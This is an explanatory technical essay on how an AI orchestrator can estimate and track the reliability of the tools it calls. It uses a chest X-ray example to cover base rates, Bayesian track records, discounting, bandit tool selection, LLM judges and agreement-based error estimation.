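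| | Finding in 50% of cases | Finding in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct yes | 450 | 45 |
| Wrong yes | 50 | 95 |
| Correct no | 450 | 855 |
| Wrong no | 50 | 5 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of yes outputs that are correct | 90% | 32% |
| Share of no outputs that are correct | 90% | 99.4% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. When the finding is rare, however, the 10% of mistakes on 950 healthy X-rays outnumber the 90% of successes on 50 abnormal ones. The share of yes outputs that are correct is the positive predictive value. With prevalence p, the share of cases that have the finding, it equals

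sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

With p at 5%, this is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. EBSCO's *Diagnostic testing and mathematics* warns that sensitivity and specificity alone can mislead for this reason. An orchestrator also needs an estimate of how common the finding is among the cases it handles.

Overall accuracy can even favour a worthless tool. If 5% of X-rays show the finding, a program that returns no for every X-ray is right 95% of the time, which is better than classifier A, yet it never detects the finding.

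The split between sensitivity and specificity also matters when tools conflict. Classifier B, which returned "no" in the earlier example, might have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 65% instead of 80% on both. If half of all cases have the finding, its accuracy is still 80%, but 93% of its "no" outputs are correct, so its "no" deserves slightly more trust than A's "yes". If its sensitivity is 65% and its specificity is 95%, only 73% of its "no" outputs are correct. Someone who knows only the 80% accuracy cannot tell these situations apart. The MedRAX classifier covers 18 conditions, so it needs a sensitivity and a specificity for each one.

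### Which cases to count

A tool's reliability varies with the class of cases. CheXagent, for example, got very different scores on two chest X-ray benchmarks. Suppose a group of hospitals has scored 2,000 of a tool's past answers, and one of the hospitals now has a new question about pneumonia.

| Class of past questions | Scored answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All X-ray questions | 2,000 | 90% |
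| Pneumonia questions | 200 | 75% |
| Questions from this hospital | 100 | 94% |
| Pneumonia questions from this hospital | 8 | 88% |

The new question belongs to all four classes. The last one fits it best but contains only eight answers, and one more mistake would have lowered the figure from 88% to 75%. The class of pneumonia questions and the class of questions from this hospital are both larger, but they support opposite conclusions and neither contains the other. This is the reference-class problem, which Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, describe as one case belonging to two classes that have different probabilities, where neither class contains the other. Narrower classes resemble the case more closely but contain fewer observations. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects all the main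 interpretations of probability, including those that do not define probability by counting.

Philosophers have also asked how finely to divide the cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by James Beebe to use the broadest class in which no further division would change the success rate. Critics reply that this rule may not select a single class, or may lead to classes so narrow that each contains only right answers or only wrong ones. The success rate for such a narrow class would be useless for prediction, because choosing the class would require already knowing whether the answer is right. Jack Lyons suggests dividing cases by the factors that affect the process itself, as lighting affects vision. For an X-ray tool, the file format can be such a factor, as it is for the segmentation tool in MedRAX, but the day of the week probably isn't.

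Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem becomes easier with many predictions. Suppose one developer estimates the tool's reliability by type of question and another by hospital. They collect the cases for which the hospital-based estimate is clearly higher and check how often the tool was right. The tool's accuracy on those cases is a single percentage, so it cannot match both developers' average estimates, and at least one developer has to make a correction. Repeating this reduces the number of cases on which they disagree. The method needs many cases with known answers, and it does not determine the right class for a particular X-ray.

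### Three hard cases

A provider may update a tool without changing how its output looks. In an example from Zhang, Lin and colleagues, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. A profiling tool used to label this user's interest "local sports". After an update it returns "blockchain", in the same format and with no error message. Under the definition above, the new version is a different tool with its own reliability. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence expires when the model or the tool chain changes. That seems a little too strict, because many updates change very little, so the old record is still a reason to expect similar performance. But that record does not measure the new version's reliability, and an orchestrator that calls a model on someone else's server may not detect the update.

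A tool's success rate can also change without an update, because the cases it handles change. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the related question of which period to count, with the example of weather forecasts, which are more reliable now than twenty years ago. Counting only recent answers creates the same trade-off as choosing a narrow class, since a shorter period contains fewer observations.

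A tool can also correctly answer a badly put question. If a user asks about the right lung and the orchestrator asks the tool about the left, a correct answer about the left lung is a success for the tool and an error by the orchestrator. The log must therefore contain the question as well as the answer. It is harder to score the box that the MedRAX grounding model returned for "tension pneumothorax" when CheXagent had reported none. If the condition was absent, the box may be correct if the model's task is to find the best match for a phrase, but it is wrong if the task is to locate a condition only where one exists. The model's developers may have had the first task in mind, but an orchestrator that treats a box as evidence of disease should score the model on the second.

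A search tool may accurately return a page that contains a false statement. The tool has succeeded if its job is to find relevant pages, but it has failed if the orchestrator uses it to answer a factual question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sanford Goldberg makes a similar point about human testimony. A listener may understand a speaker perfectly and still form an unjustified belief because the speaker's own observation was not reliable enough. A search engine's developer can reasonably score whether it found the right page, but an orchestrator that repeats a statement from that page has to score whether the statement was true.

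## Keeping a track record for each tool

A track record starts as a log with one entry for each tool output, which the harness or a separate program has to keep. An entry for classifier A from the earlier example might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Classifier A, version 2.1 | Separating results from before and after an update |
| Case | X-ray 4417, adult, portable scanner, "Is pneumonia present?" | Estimating reliability for one kind of case |
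| Output | Yes | Counting wrong yeses and wrong noes separately |
| Stated confidence | 0.83 | Checking calibration |
| Score | Correct | Counting successes |
| Source of the score | CT scan two days later | Judging how dependable the score is |
| Date | 14 October 2026 | Giving recent results more weight |

The case number links entries for different tools, so a developer can check whether A and B fail on the same X-rays. The log should include the source of each score because a follow-up scan is better evidence than a second model's opinion, and when a score isn't based on ground truth, the scorer's mistakes end up in the record. The full entries are worth keeping along with the totals. If a hospital later suspects that portable scanners cause errors, it can use the entries to count errors by scanner, which it couldn't do from the totals alone.

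*Bayesian-Agent* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps similar records for an agent's skills, the written procedures that it reuses across tasks. The entries also include the type of failure and the tokens, turns and time used. Some systems log much less. For example, *AnyAct* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as a success if the tool's software reports that it ran, so it would log a misread X-ray as a success.

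### From scores to an estimate

Suppose the log contains 20 scored answers from classifier A, and 18 are correct. The raw success rate is 90%, but that figure does not show how many answers it is based on. The rate is also extreme when there are very few answers, since after the first one it is either 100% or 0%.

The Beta-Bernoulli model deals with both problems. It assumes that each answer is correct with the same unknown probability θ, independently of the others. Before any evidence, it describes beliefs about θ with a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

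θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1).

The probability of a particular sequence with s correct and f wrong answers is θ^s × (1−θ)^f. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which gives

θ^(α+s−1) × (1−θ)^(β+f−1).

This is another Beta distribution, with parameters α + s and β + f, so the program that keeps the record only has to add 1 to α after each correct answer and 1 to β after each wrong one. With the updated values, the mean is α / (α + β) and the variance is αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)].

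Setting α and β to 1 at the start gives a uniform prior, under which every value of θ is equally likely.

| Correct answers | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None scored yet | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 1 of 1 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 18 of 20 | Beta(19, 3) | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 180 of 200 | Beta(181, 21) | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The last two rows both have a raw success rate of 90%, but the standard deviation in the last row is less than a third as large. Twenty answers are too few to rank similar tools. If tool A is right 90% of the time, tool B is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, B will do at least as well as A over 20 answers about a quarter of the time. Over 200 answers, this happens less than 1% of the time.

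Published figures can make these records look more precise than they are. *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the standard deviations for an agent's stored procedures were below 0.05 once α + β exceeded 30. By the formula above, when α + β is just over 30, the standard deviation is that low only for procedures that succeed more than about 91% of the time. At a success rate of 75%, it would be about 0.08.

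The mean of the Beta distribution is sometimes further from the truth than the raw rate. Wu and colleagues show that, with a uniform prior and n scored outcomes, the mean has the lower expected squared error only if the tool's true reliability θ satisfies θ(1−θ) ≥ n / (8n + 4). For 20 outcomes, this means a reliability between about 14% and 86%. Classifier A, at 90%, is just outside that range, so the raw rate does slightly better, because the uniform prior pulls the mean towards 50%. A prior based on similar tools would remove this difference.

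Wu and colleagues also compared the Bayesian record with raw success rates on 40 financial reasoning tasks. With their own harness, the agent solved 28 tasks with each of two models when it used the Bayesian record, and 15 and 18 when it used raw success rates. With another harness, it solved 21 and 26 tasks with the Bayesian record, and 21 and 23 with raw success rates. The large gap on the first harness is weak evidence that the Bayesian record gives better estimates, because many of the raw-rate runs there ended before producing a valid output.

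### Small counts and pooling

The Beta-Bernoulli model treats all the cases it counts as alike, so it works best on narrow classes of cases. But a narrow class may contain very few cases. In the earlier hospital example, only eight past answers concerned pneumonia at the same hospital, and seven of them were correct.

Pooling uses a broader class to fill the gap. The developer takes the success rate μ in the broader class and treats it as if it were worth m earlier answers. With s correct answers out of n in the narrow class, the estimate is

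(m × μ + s) / (m + n).

The tool was right on 75% of pneumonia questions across all hospitals. With m set to 20, the estimate for this hospital is (15 + 7) / 28, or 79%. If the hospital later has 70 correct answers out of 80 scored, the estimate rises to 85%, close to the hospital's own rate of 87.5%. The broader class has less influence on the estimate as the hospital's own count grows.

The right value of m depends on how much reliability varies between hospitals. A value of 20 fits a standard deviation of about nine percentage points around the 75% average. If hospitals differ more than that, m should be smaller, because too large a value hides real weaknesses. With m = 20, a tool that got only 3 of the 8 answers right would still have an estimate of 64%.

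Pooling does not remove the reference-class problem, because the estimate still depends on which group's rate is used as μ. The tool was right on 94% of all questions from this hospital, and using that rate as μ raises the estimate from 79% to 92%.

*BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) uses regression so that nobody has to choose the classes in advance. Its sources are other language models that a central model can consult. It represents each question as a vector, a list of numbers, taken from the central model's internal activations. A linear model then uses the source, the question and the content of the answer to predict whether the answer is correct. A correct answer from one source raises the estimate for that source mainly on questions with similar vectors.

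In one test, a lead model took 2,417 questions that the dataset had already split into parts and assigned each part to one of seven workers. An evaluator checked each result, and the lead model could try another worker after a failure. Choosing workers by regression rather than by past success counts raised the share of questions completed by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the lead model. In a separate test, scores for about 170 questions, under 1% of the total, were enough for a clear gain with the regression method.

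The estimates are more useful for ranking sources than as probabilities. When Feng and colleagues replaced advisers' answers with misleading ones, so that the advisers were almost never right, the regression still estimated their reliability at about 20%.

### Discounting old results

The records described so far give a result from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday, so they are slow to reflect a change in the tool. After 200 correct answers in a row, a record with a uniform prior has a mean of 201/202, or 0.995. If an update then breaks the tool completely, the mean falls below 0.90 only after 22 wrong answers in a row.

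Discounting shrinks the old counts before adding each new result. With a discount factor of 0.95, the update after each scored call is

s ← 0.95 × s + 1 if the answer was correct, or 0.95 × s if it was wrong,

and likewise for f, the count of wrong answers. The prior's two counts stay at 1. After a long run, s and f add up to about 20 however many calls the tool has handled, because 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20.

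| Results after 200 correct answers | Mean, no discounting | Mean, discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong answers yet | 0.995 | 0.955 |
| 1 wrong | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 2 wrong | 0.985 | 0.866 |
| 22 wrong | 0.897 | 0.340 |

The discounted record falls below 0.90 after two wrong answers instead of 22, but it reacts just as sharply to bad luck. For a tool whose accuracy stays at 90%, the discounted mean varies around 0.86 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and more calls don't reduce that variation. If an orchestrator kept discounted records for classifiers A and B, B's record would be better than A's roughly one time in ten, even though A is more reliable. Without discounting, this would be very rare after 200 calls each.

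The best discount factor therefore depends on how often the tool changes. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) uses a factor of 0.997 when choosing among language models whose providers may update them without notice, so a result keeps about 37% of its weight after 333 requests. A specialist model running on a hospital's own computers changes only when someone installs a new version. Its record needs little discounting between updates, provided the patients and scanners stay much the same.

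When the version does change, an agent can multiply the old counts by 0.1 as a simple compromise between keeping the record and discarding it. This turns 180 correct out of 200 into 18 out of 20, which lowers the estimate only slightly but lets new results change it much more easily. Xu and colleagues detect changes in a tool's published specification by fingerprinting it. When the fingerprint changes, they reassess the documentation but keep the full history of past calls. This check would miss an update that leaves the specification unchanged.

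To react quickly, *AnyAct* also calculates a success rate over a window of recent calls and subtracts a penalty once consecutive failures pass a threshold. If a tool's errors are independent, a streak of failures is strong evidence that its reliability has changed, because a tool that is right 90% of the time has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting its next three answers all wrong. Errors may not be independent for an X-ray classifier, since three difficult images from one patient can produce three errors in a row.

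### Tools the orchestrator no longer calls

Discounting helps only if new results keep arriving. Suppose classifier A's first scored answer is wrong and B's is right. With a uniform prior, A's estimate is 0.33 and B's is 0.67. An orchestrator that always calls the tool with the higher estimate will now call B, whose estimate will settle near 0.80. It will probably never call A again, although A is the better classifier. The same thing happens after a temporary fault, because once the orchestrator has switched to another tool, it records no new results that could show the first one has recovered.

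An orchestrator can avoid this problem by calling all three classifiers on every X-ray. A developer can also rerun an unused model on stored X-rays with known answers. But when each call costs money or takes time, or when the tool depends on a live service, the orchestrator has to sometimes call tools that currently look worse. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) treats tool selection as an instance of this exploration problem.

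A bandit algorithm is the usual way to choose among tools while still learning how reliable they are. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine just played. One common rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each tool's estimate and chooses the tool with the highest total. If the bonus is one standard deviation, a tool with 18 correct answers out of 20 has an estimate of 0.86 and a total of about 0.94, while a tool with 180 out of 200 has an estimate of 0.90 and a total of about 0.92. The orchestrator therefore calls the first tool, even though its estimate is lower. The first tool's bonus shrinks as results accumulate, so if the tool turns out to be worse, its total falls below the second tool's and the orchestrator switches.

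A contextual bandit also takes account of the current question. LinUCB, the version used in several tool-selection systems, represents the question as a vector x and keeps two quantities for each tool. A is a matrix that grows with each call and b is a vector that grows with each success. The tool's score is

θ̂ᵀx + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), where θ̂ = A⁻¹b.

The first term predicts success on this question, and the second is the bonus, with α setting its size. If every question had the same one-number vector, x = 1, and the record started with A = 1 and b = 0, then after s successes in n calls the first term would be s / (n + 1) and the bonus α / √(n + 1). LinUCB thus resembles the simple counts above, but it can learn that a tool does well on some questions and badly on others.

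### RATED, step by step

Chen and Liao (2026), in *RATED*, apply a discounted form of LinUCB to a collection of 5,172 tools. The program makes each choice as follows:

1. Retrieval: one neural network turns the query into a vector and another has already done the same for each tool's documentation. The program keeps the ten tools whose vectors match the query best.
2. Metadata prior: each tool has a starting score between 0 and 1, based on how well its name fits its description (50%), which platform lists it (30%) and how long its description and tags are (20%). No one has to run the tool to calculate this score, but a supplier can raise it by rewriting the description.
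3. Discounted LinUCB: the program calculates a bandit score for each of the ten tools from its past calls. The discount factor is 0.95 and α is 0.1.
4. Fused score: the final score is 0.75 × match + 0.15 × bandit score + 0.10 × metadata score. The program runs the tool with the highest total.
5. Update: the result is 1 if the call ran and 0 if it produced an error or timed out. The program multiplies the chosen tool's A and b by 0.95 and adds the new result. The records of the other tools stay the same.

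The bandit score has a small weight, but that is enough to move a broken tool below a close substitute, since close substitutes often match a query almost equally well. If the broken tool's bandit score drops from 1 to 0, its final score falls by 0.15, which cancels a lead of 0.20 in how well it matches the query.

Chen and Liao simulated an outage in which 30% of the tools stopped working. They left the most frequently needed tenth of the tools working and disabled the next most frequently needed ones. The table covers the 3,000 choices after the outage began. A choice counts as a success only if the tool worked and was the one labelled correct for the query.

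| Method | Chose a failed tool | Success |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM retriever, which ranks tools by their documentation | 86.2% | 10.5% |
| RATED without results from past calls | 19.4% | 78.7% |
| RATED | 2.9% | 82.1% |
| Permanent blacklist after one failure | 1.9% | 80.2% |
| Up to three attempts per query, no memory | 19.1% | 82.9% |

The track record accounts for only part of the drop from 86.2% to 2.9%. Without results from past calls, RATED chose failed tools in 19.4% of cases, so most of the improvement over ToolLLM came from other parts of the system, and the record accounts for the rest. Success rose by only 3.4 points, probably because a working substitute usually earned no credit unless it was the labelled tool.

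Two much simpler methods did about as well. A permanent blacklist chose failed tools even less often than RATED, and trying up to three tools per query succeeded slightly more often but needed extra calls. The test favoured the blacklist because the failed tools never recovered. In ordinary use, the blacklist would exclude a good tool after a single timeout.

RATED might also be slow to detect a tool's recovery, which the test could not show. It updates only the tool it has just called, so an unused tool's uncertainty bonus never grows. Taberner-Miller addresses this in *ParetoBandit* by increasing the bonus with the number of requests since the router last used or updated a model. At a discount factor of 0.997, the bonus doubles after about 460 requests, and a cap limits it to about 14 times its original size. Even a model with a poor record therefore eventually gets another chance, unless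 its price rules it out.

For specialist models, a bigger limitation is that Chen and Liao count any call that runs as a success, even if the output is wrong. The same algorithm could learn from correctness scores, but these often arrive long after the call. *ParetoBandit* handles this delay by storing the vector for each request, so a person's rating can still update the record hours later.

### Putting the record in the prompt

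In RATED, a program uses the record to choose the tool, so no language model has to interpret it. Other systems give the record to the orchestrator as text. In *ToolMem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns scored examples into short notes on what each tool does well or badly. One note might record that a certain image generator is good at rendering short text. For each new task, the agent retrieves the most relevant notes and uses them to predict how well each tool will do.

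With six text-generation models as the tools, these notes reduced the average error in predicted quality scores by 14.8%. About nine tenths of that improvement came from the weakest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, and the predictions got slightly worse for two of the others. Giving the agent the raw examples instead of notes nearly doubled the error for three of the stronger models. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that their models made better use of a history after first summarising it. Xiao and colleagues also found that the notes increased how often agents chose the best tool by 21 and 24 percentage points on two benchmarks.

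A language model can also do the statistics itself. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that current models with access to code can update probabilities well within a conversation. The paper still recommends keeping an explicit record of the model's current beliefs, so that they stay consistent across conversations and people can inspect them.

Bayesian Tool Memory, from Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, puts Beta estimates directly in the prompt. For each pair of tool and error type, it estimates how often the agent still completes its task after that tool produces that error. This differs from the tool's reliability because it depends on how skilfully the agent recovers. A tool that fails often can have a high value if a second attempt usually works. The first estimates come from the agent's own runs on 937 customer-service tasks, and the program updates them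 after each later task. Similar estimates cover switches from one tool to another, but each is based on only 6 to 20 observations.

The prompt lists these probabilities by tool, along with possible substitutes and instructions for using them. The model should retry if recovery is likely, switch if a substitute looks better, and ask the user or hand over the task if neither looks promising. It must also follow fixed rules, such as retrying at least once and checking that a substitute has returned all the necessary data.

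Chen, Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 402 new tasks in which up to 40% of tool calls went wrong. Six of the nine error types produced an explicit message, such as a timeout, and the other three were silent. The memory raised the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B completed from 20.1% to 36.9% with the original tools, and from 31.9% to 43.6% when substitute tools were also available. The larger Qwen3-8B gained less, 6.0 points in the first test and 1.8 in the second. The memory also increased Qwen3-4B's token use by more than half with the original tools.

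Most of this gain did not come from the track record. Chen and colleagues separated the parts of the memory in a further test with 1,339 tasks, which included the ones behind the first estimates:

| What the prompt contained | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No memory | 23.2% |
| Learned probabilities only | 24.9% |
| Rules and substitutes, with uninformative probabilities | 33.7% |
| Rules and substitutes, with learned probabilities | 37.8% |
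| Rules and substitutes, with probabilities learned during the test | 40.8% |

The learned probabilities alone added 1.7 points, which is small enough to be chance. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that a reliability label next to an output has little effect. But the probabilities added 4.1 points when the prompt also contained rules and substitutes, and learning them during the test added 7.1. A track record therefore seems to help more when the prompt also includes instructions for using it. Wu and colleagues' program keeps the numbers out of the prompt and converts them into instructions, such as a warning once the same type of failure has occurred twice.

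The memory was least useful for silent errors. It raised completion by 12 to 25 points for the six error types with an explicit message, but by only 2.7 points for out-of-date values. When the tool returned plausible wrong values, completion was lower with the memory, falling from 33.8% to 29.2%. A likely reason is that the agent has to recognise an error before it can look up the chance of recovering from it.

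## Scoring a tool when the right answer is unknown

Building a tool's track record requires scoring its outputs, but in ordinary use most outputs are never scored because the right answer is unknown. A hospital, for example, uses X-ray classifiers because it doesn't already know what every X-ray shows. Developers can get scores from five sources, which differ in cost and in the errors they introduce.

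| Source of the score | Main cost | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcome, such as a CT scan | Days or months of waiting | Patients who have a follow-up differ from those who don't |
| Expert label | A specialist's time on every case | The expert's mistakes count against the tool |
| Test cases with known answers | Collecting the cases and keeping them current | Test cases may differ from everyday ones |
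| Agreement between tools | Extra tool calls | Tools that make the same mistakes confirm one another |
| A language model acting as judge | One model call per output | The judge may be lenient, strict or wrong in the same way as the agent |

### Outcomes, experts and test cases

A later CT scan is strong evidence about one patient, but doctors don't order scans at random. Suppose classifier A has 90% accuracy and 90% sensitivity in a screening programme where 5% of X-rays show the finding. Out of 1,000 X-rays, it returns yes for 140 and no for 860. Every patient with a yes has a scan, but only one in ten of the others does. The log contains 226 scores, which give A an apparent accuracy of 58%. Its apparent sensitivity is 99%, because most patients whose finding it missed never had a scan. Statisticians call this verification bias. Counting each scored no ten times would correct it, but only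 if doctors chose at random which of those patients to scan.

Expert labels arrive sooner, but experts also make mistakes. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) gives the example of judging junior clinicians' diagnoses against a senior colleague's. If the senior clinician is sometimes wrong, the juniors' error rates will generally look too high. Similarly, if tool A is right 90% of the time, the expert is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on only 86% of X-rays. If both tend to miss the same faint findings, they will agree more often, and A may look more accurate than it is.

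Test cases with known answers are the only source of evidence that a developer can reuse whenever a tool changes. But the score only measures how well the tool does on those cases. CheXagent did much better on one benchmark than on another, and a hospital's own patients could differ from both. If the cases come from a public dataset, the tool may also have seen them in training.

### A language model as judge

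A language model can score every output within seconds, which no expert can do, but its scores may be too generous. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored the correctness of a chatbot's answers to students' questions about policies on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4's scores averaged 1.44, and the human raters' averaged 1.24.

The two sets of scores also matched poorly answer by answer, with a kappa of 0.14. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

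κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Measurement in Health and Disease* illustrates why correcting for chance matters with two observers, one who chooses yes in 20 of 100 cases and one who always chooses no. They agree 80% of the time, but chance alone would produce the same 80%, so kappa is 0. The GPT-5.4 judge did better, with a kappa of 0.40, on the narrower question of whether the chatbot's answer was grounded in the text it had retrieved.

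A judge can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge graded answers to legal questions, and people checked its grades against official answers. The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge rejected 10.8% that people accepted and accepted only 0.9% that people rejected. As a result, it marked 62.1% of the answers correct, while people marked 72.0% correct.

Whether the judge has a reference answer probably explains some of this difference. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that rely only on references reject correct answers the references omit. Even when a reference is complete, judges may not follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with conflicting ones and found that judges often relied on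 their own knowledge instead. A new X-ray has no reference answer, so a judge is more likely to be too lenient with the tools that read it.

A developer can estimate a judge's bias by having an expert label a sample of the same outputs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for this bias can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. That limit may well apply when a general model judges a specialist model's X-ray readings.

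### Estimating reliability from agreement alone

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate the error rates of several observers assessing the same patients, without knowing any patient's true condition. The method works because accurate observers agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do.

A simple version with three yes-or-no tools shows how this works. Assume that each tool is equally accurate on X-rays with and without the finding, and that the tools' errors are independent. Tools 1 and 2 are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

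a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Write θ for 2p − 1, which is 0 for a tool that guesses and 1 for a perfect tool. Suppose the log for classifiers A, B and C contains these agreement rates:

| Pair | Agreement rate | 2a − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.74 | θ_A θ_B = 0.48 |
| A and C | 0.66 | θ_A θ_C = 0.32 |
| B and C | 0.62 | θ_B θ_C = 0.24 |

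Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives θ_A² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so θ_A is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. These are the true values from the running example, calculated without using the correct answers. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) uses this identity to estimate the reliability of people who label data for pay.

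Two tools would not be enough, because an agreement rate of 0.74 fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 98% and 75%. Even with three tools, the calculation gives only the square of θ, so its sign is unknown. Three tools that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree just as often as A, B and C, so the developer has to assume that the tools are better than guessing on average.

The method also needs more cases than direct scoring. With 200 X-rays, the standard error of A's estimate is about 5.6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 if an expert had scored A's answers on the same X-rays. Matching the precision of expert scoring would take about seven times as many cases. Weak tools increase the number much further. According to Bonald and Combes, it can grow with the inverse fourth power of a measure of how informative the tools are. For three tools, halving every θ multiplies the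 number of cases needed by about 16.

Dawid and Skene's full method allows a tool's accuracy to differ between the two kinds of X-ray. It estimates each tool's sensitivity and specificity, along with the prevalence of the finding. With three tools, that makes seven unknowns. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, and because the patterns' shares must add up to 100%, seven of them are independent, which is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns.

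Their algorithm alternates between estimating the probable answer for each case from the tools' current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those probable answers. A program can start from the majority vote. Tool A matches the majority on 89% of X-rays, B on 85% and C on 77%. These first figures overstate the accuracy of B and C, because each tool's own vote counts towards the majority. With enough cases, further rounds move the estimates towards 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C.

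### When tools share errors

Now suppose that B and C learned from similar X-rays and tend to miss the same faint findings. Their accuracies stay at 80% and 70%, and A's errors remain independent of theirs. B and C are both wrong on 10% of X-rays instead of 6%, so they agree 70% of the time instead of 62%. The same calculation now gives very different results:

| Classifier | True reliability | Estimate, independent errors | Estimate, B and C share errors |
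|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 76% |

The best classifier, A, drops to second place because the method treats the extra agreement between B and C as a sign of accuracy, and A's disagreement with them as a sign of error. The data contain no sign of this mistake, because the false estimates reproduce all three agreement rates exactly. More X-rays would make the estimates more precise without correcting them. B overtakes A when B and C are both wrong on more than 8% of cases.

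Torrance found the same pattern in simulations of medical tests. The estimated error rates were too low for the observers who shared errors and too high for the independent ones. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives explicit formulas for the three-test estimates and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when errors are not independent.

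The correlation between B's errors and C's in this example is about 0.22. Language models' errors are often more correlated than that. Kohli asked nine models from seven companies how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, which means the nine models supply about as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies barely helped.

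If only B and C had a correlation of 0.39, the estimates would be 77% for A, 94% for B and 80% for C, which ranks A last even though it is the best classifier. If all three pairs had that correlation, the estimates would be 91%, 91% and 82%. The ranking would still be correct, though barely, but the weaker tools would look much better than they are.

Tools can agree on a wrong answer even when a question has several options, though independent tools rarely do. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Using better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

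These figures come from general language models, and specialist X-ray tools may share fewer errors. *Mind the Tool Failures* found that medical tools often fail on different cases. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that errors may be nearly independent when algorithms follow different design principles or use independent sources of information. X-ray models trained on the same public datasets would not have independent sources. Borderline cases also cause shared errors, since any tool can misread a very faint finding.

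Medical statisticians disagree about how much this matters in practice. Torrance-Rynard, in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*, found that the bias was often relatively small but could be more serious when a disease is rare and the tests have low specificity, as in population screening. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) also found that the bias was generally small, and that adding a term for shared errors worked well when it was larger. However, that term is one more unknown, and three tools supply only enough figures to estimate the others.

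A fourth tool does provide a check on independence. Suppose classifier D is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent of the others'. Let c = 2a − 1, where a is a pair's agreement rate. If all errors are independent, then c_AB × c_CD, c_AC × c_BD and c_AD × c_BC all equal 0.096, because each is the product of the same four values of θ. When B and C share errors as in the table, the last product rises to 0.160 and the other two stay the same. This shows that either B and C share errors or A and D do, but not which. Checking A against about a hundred expert labels would probably settle it, since A's reliability is 90% if B and C share errors and 81% if A and D do, and the standard error would be about 3 points.

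Contradictions offer another check that needs no labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give two models a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses their shared error. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the check alone could prove only that at least 11% were. A developer could try this with CheXagent by asking whether an X-ray shows an effusion and, separately, whether it shows none, though consistent answers could still be wrong.

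*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines agreement between classifiers with logical rules, such as the rule that an item can belong to only one of several classes. On four datasets, its estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy.

### EATS: a record that the agent scores itself

EATS, the system from Li and colleagues, adds a self-scored track record to MedRAX. For each new question it does the following:

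1. Tagging: the orchestrator turns the question and its answer options into six kinds of tag: question type, symptoms, findings, demographics, risk factors and anything the question explicitly rules out. An embedding model converts the tags into a vector of 384 numbers.
2. Retrieval: the program compares this vector with those of past questions. It selects up to three whose cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, is at least 0.99.
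3. Use: each memory entry lists the tools the agent called for that question, the arguments it gave them and a score for each call. The program adds the selected entries to the orchestrator's context, and the agent then works as MedRAX normally does.
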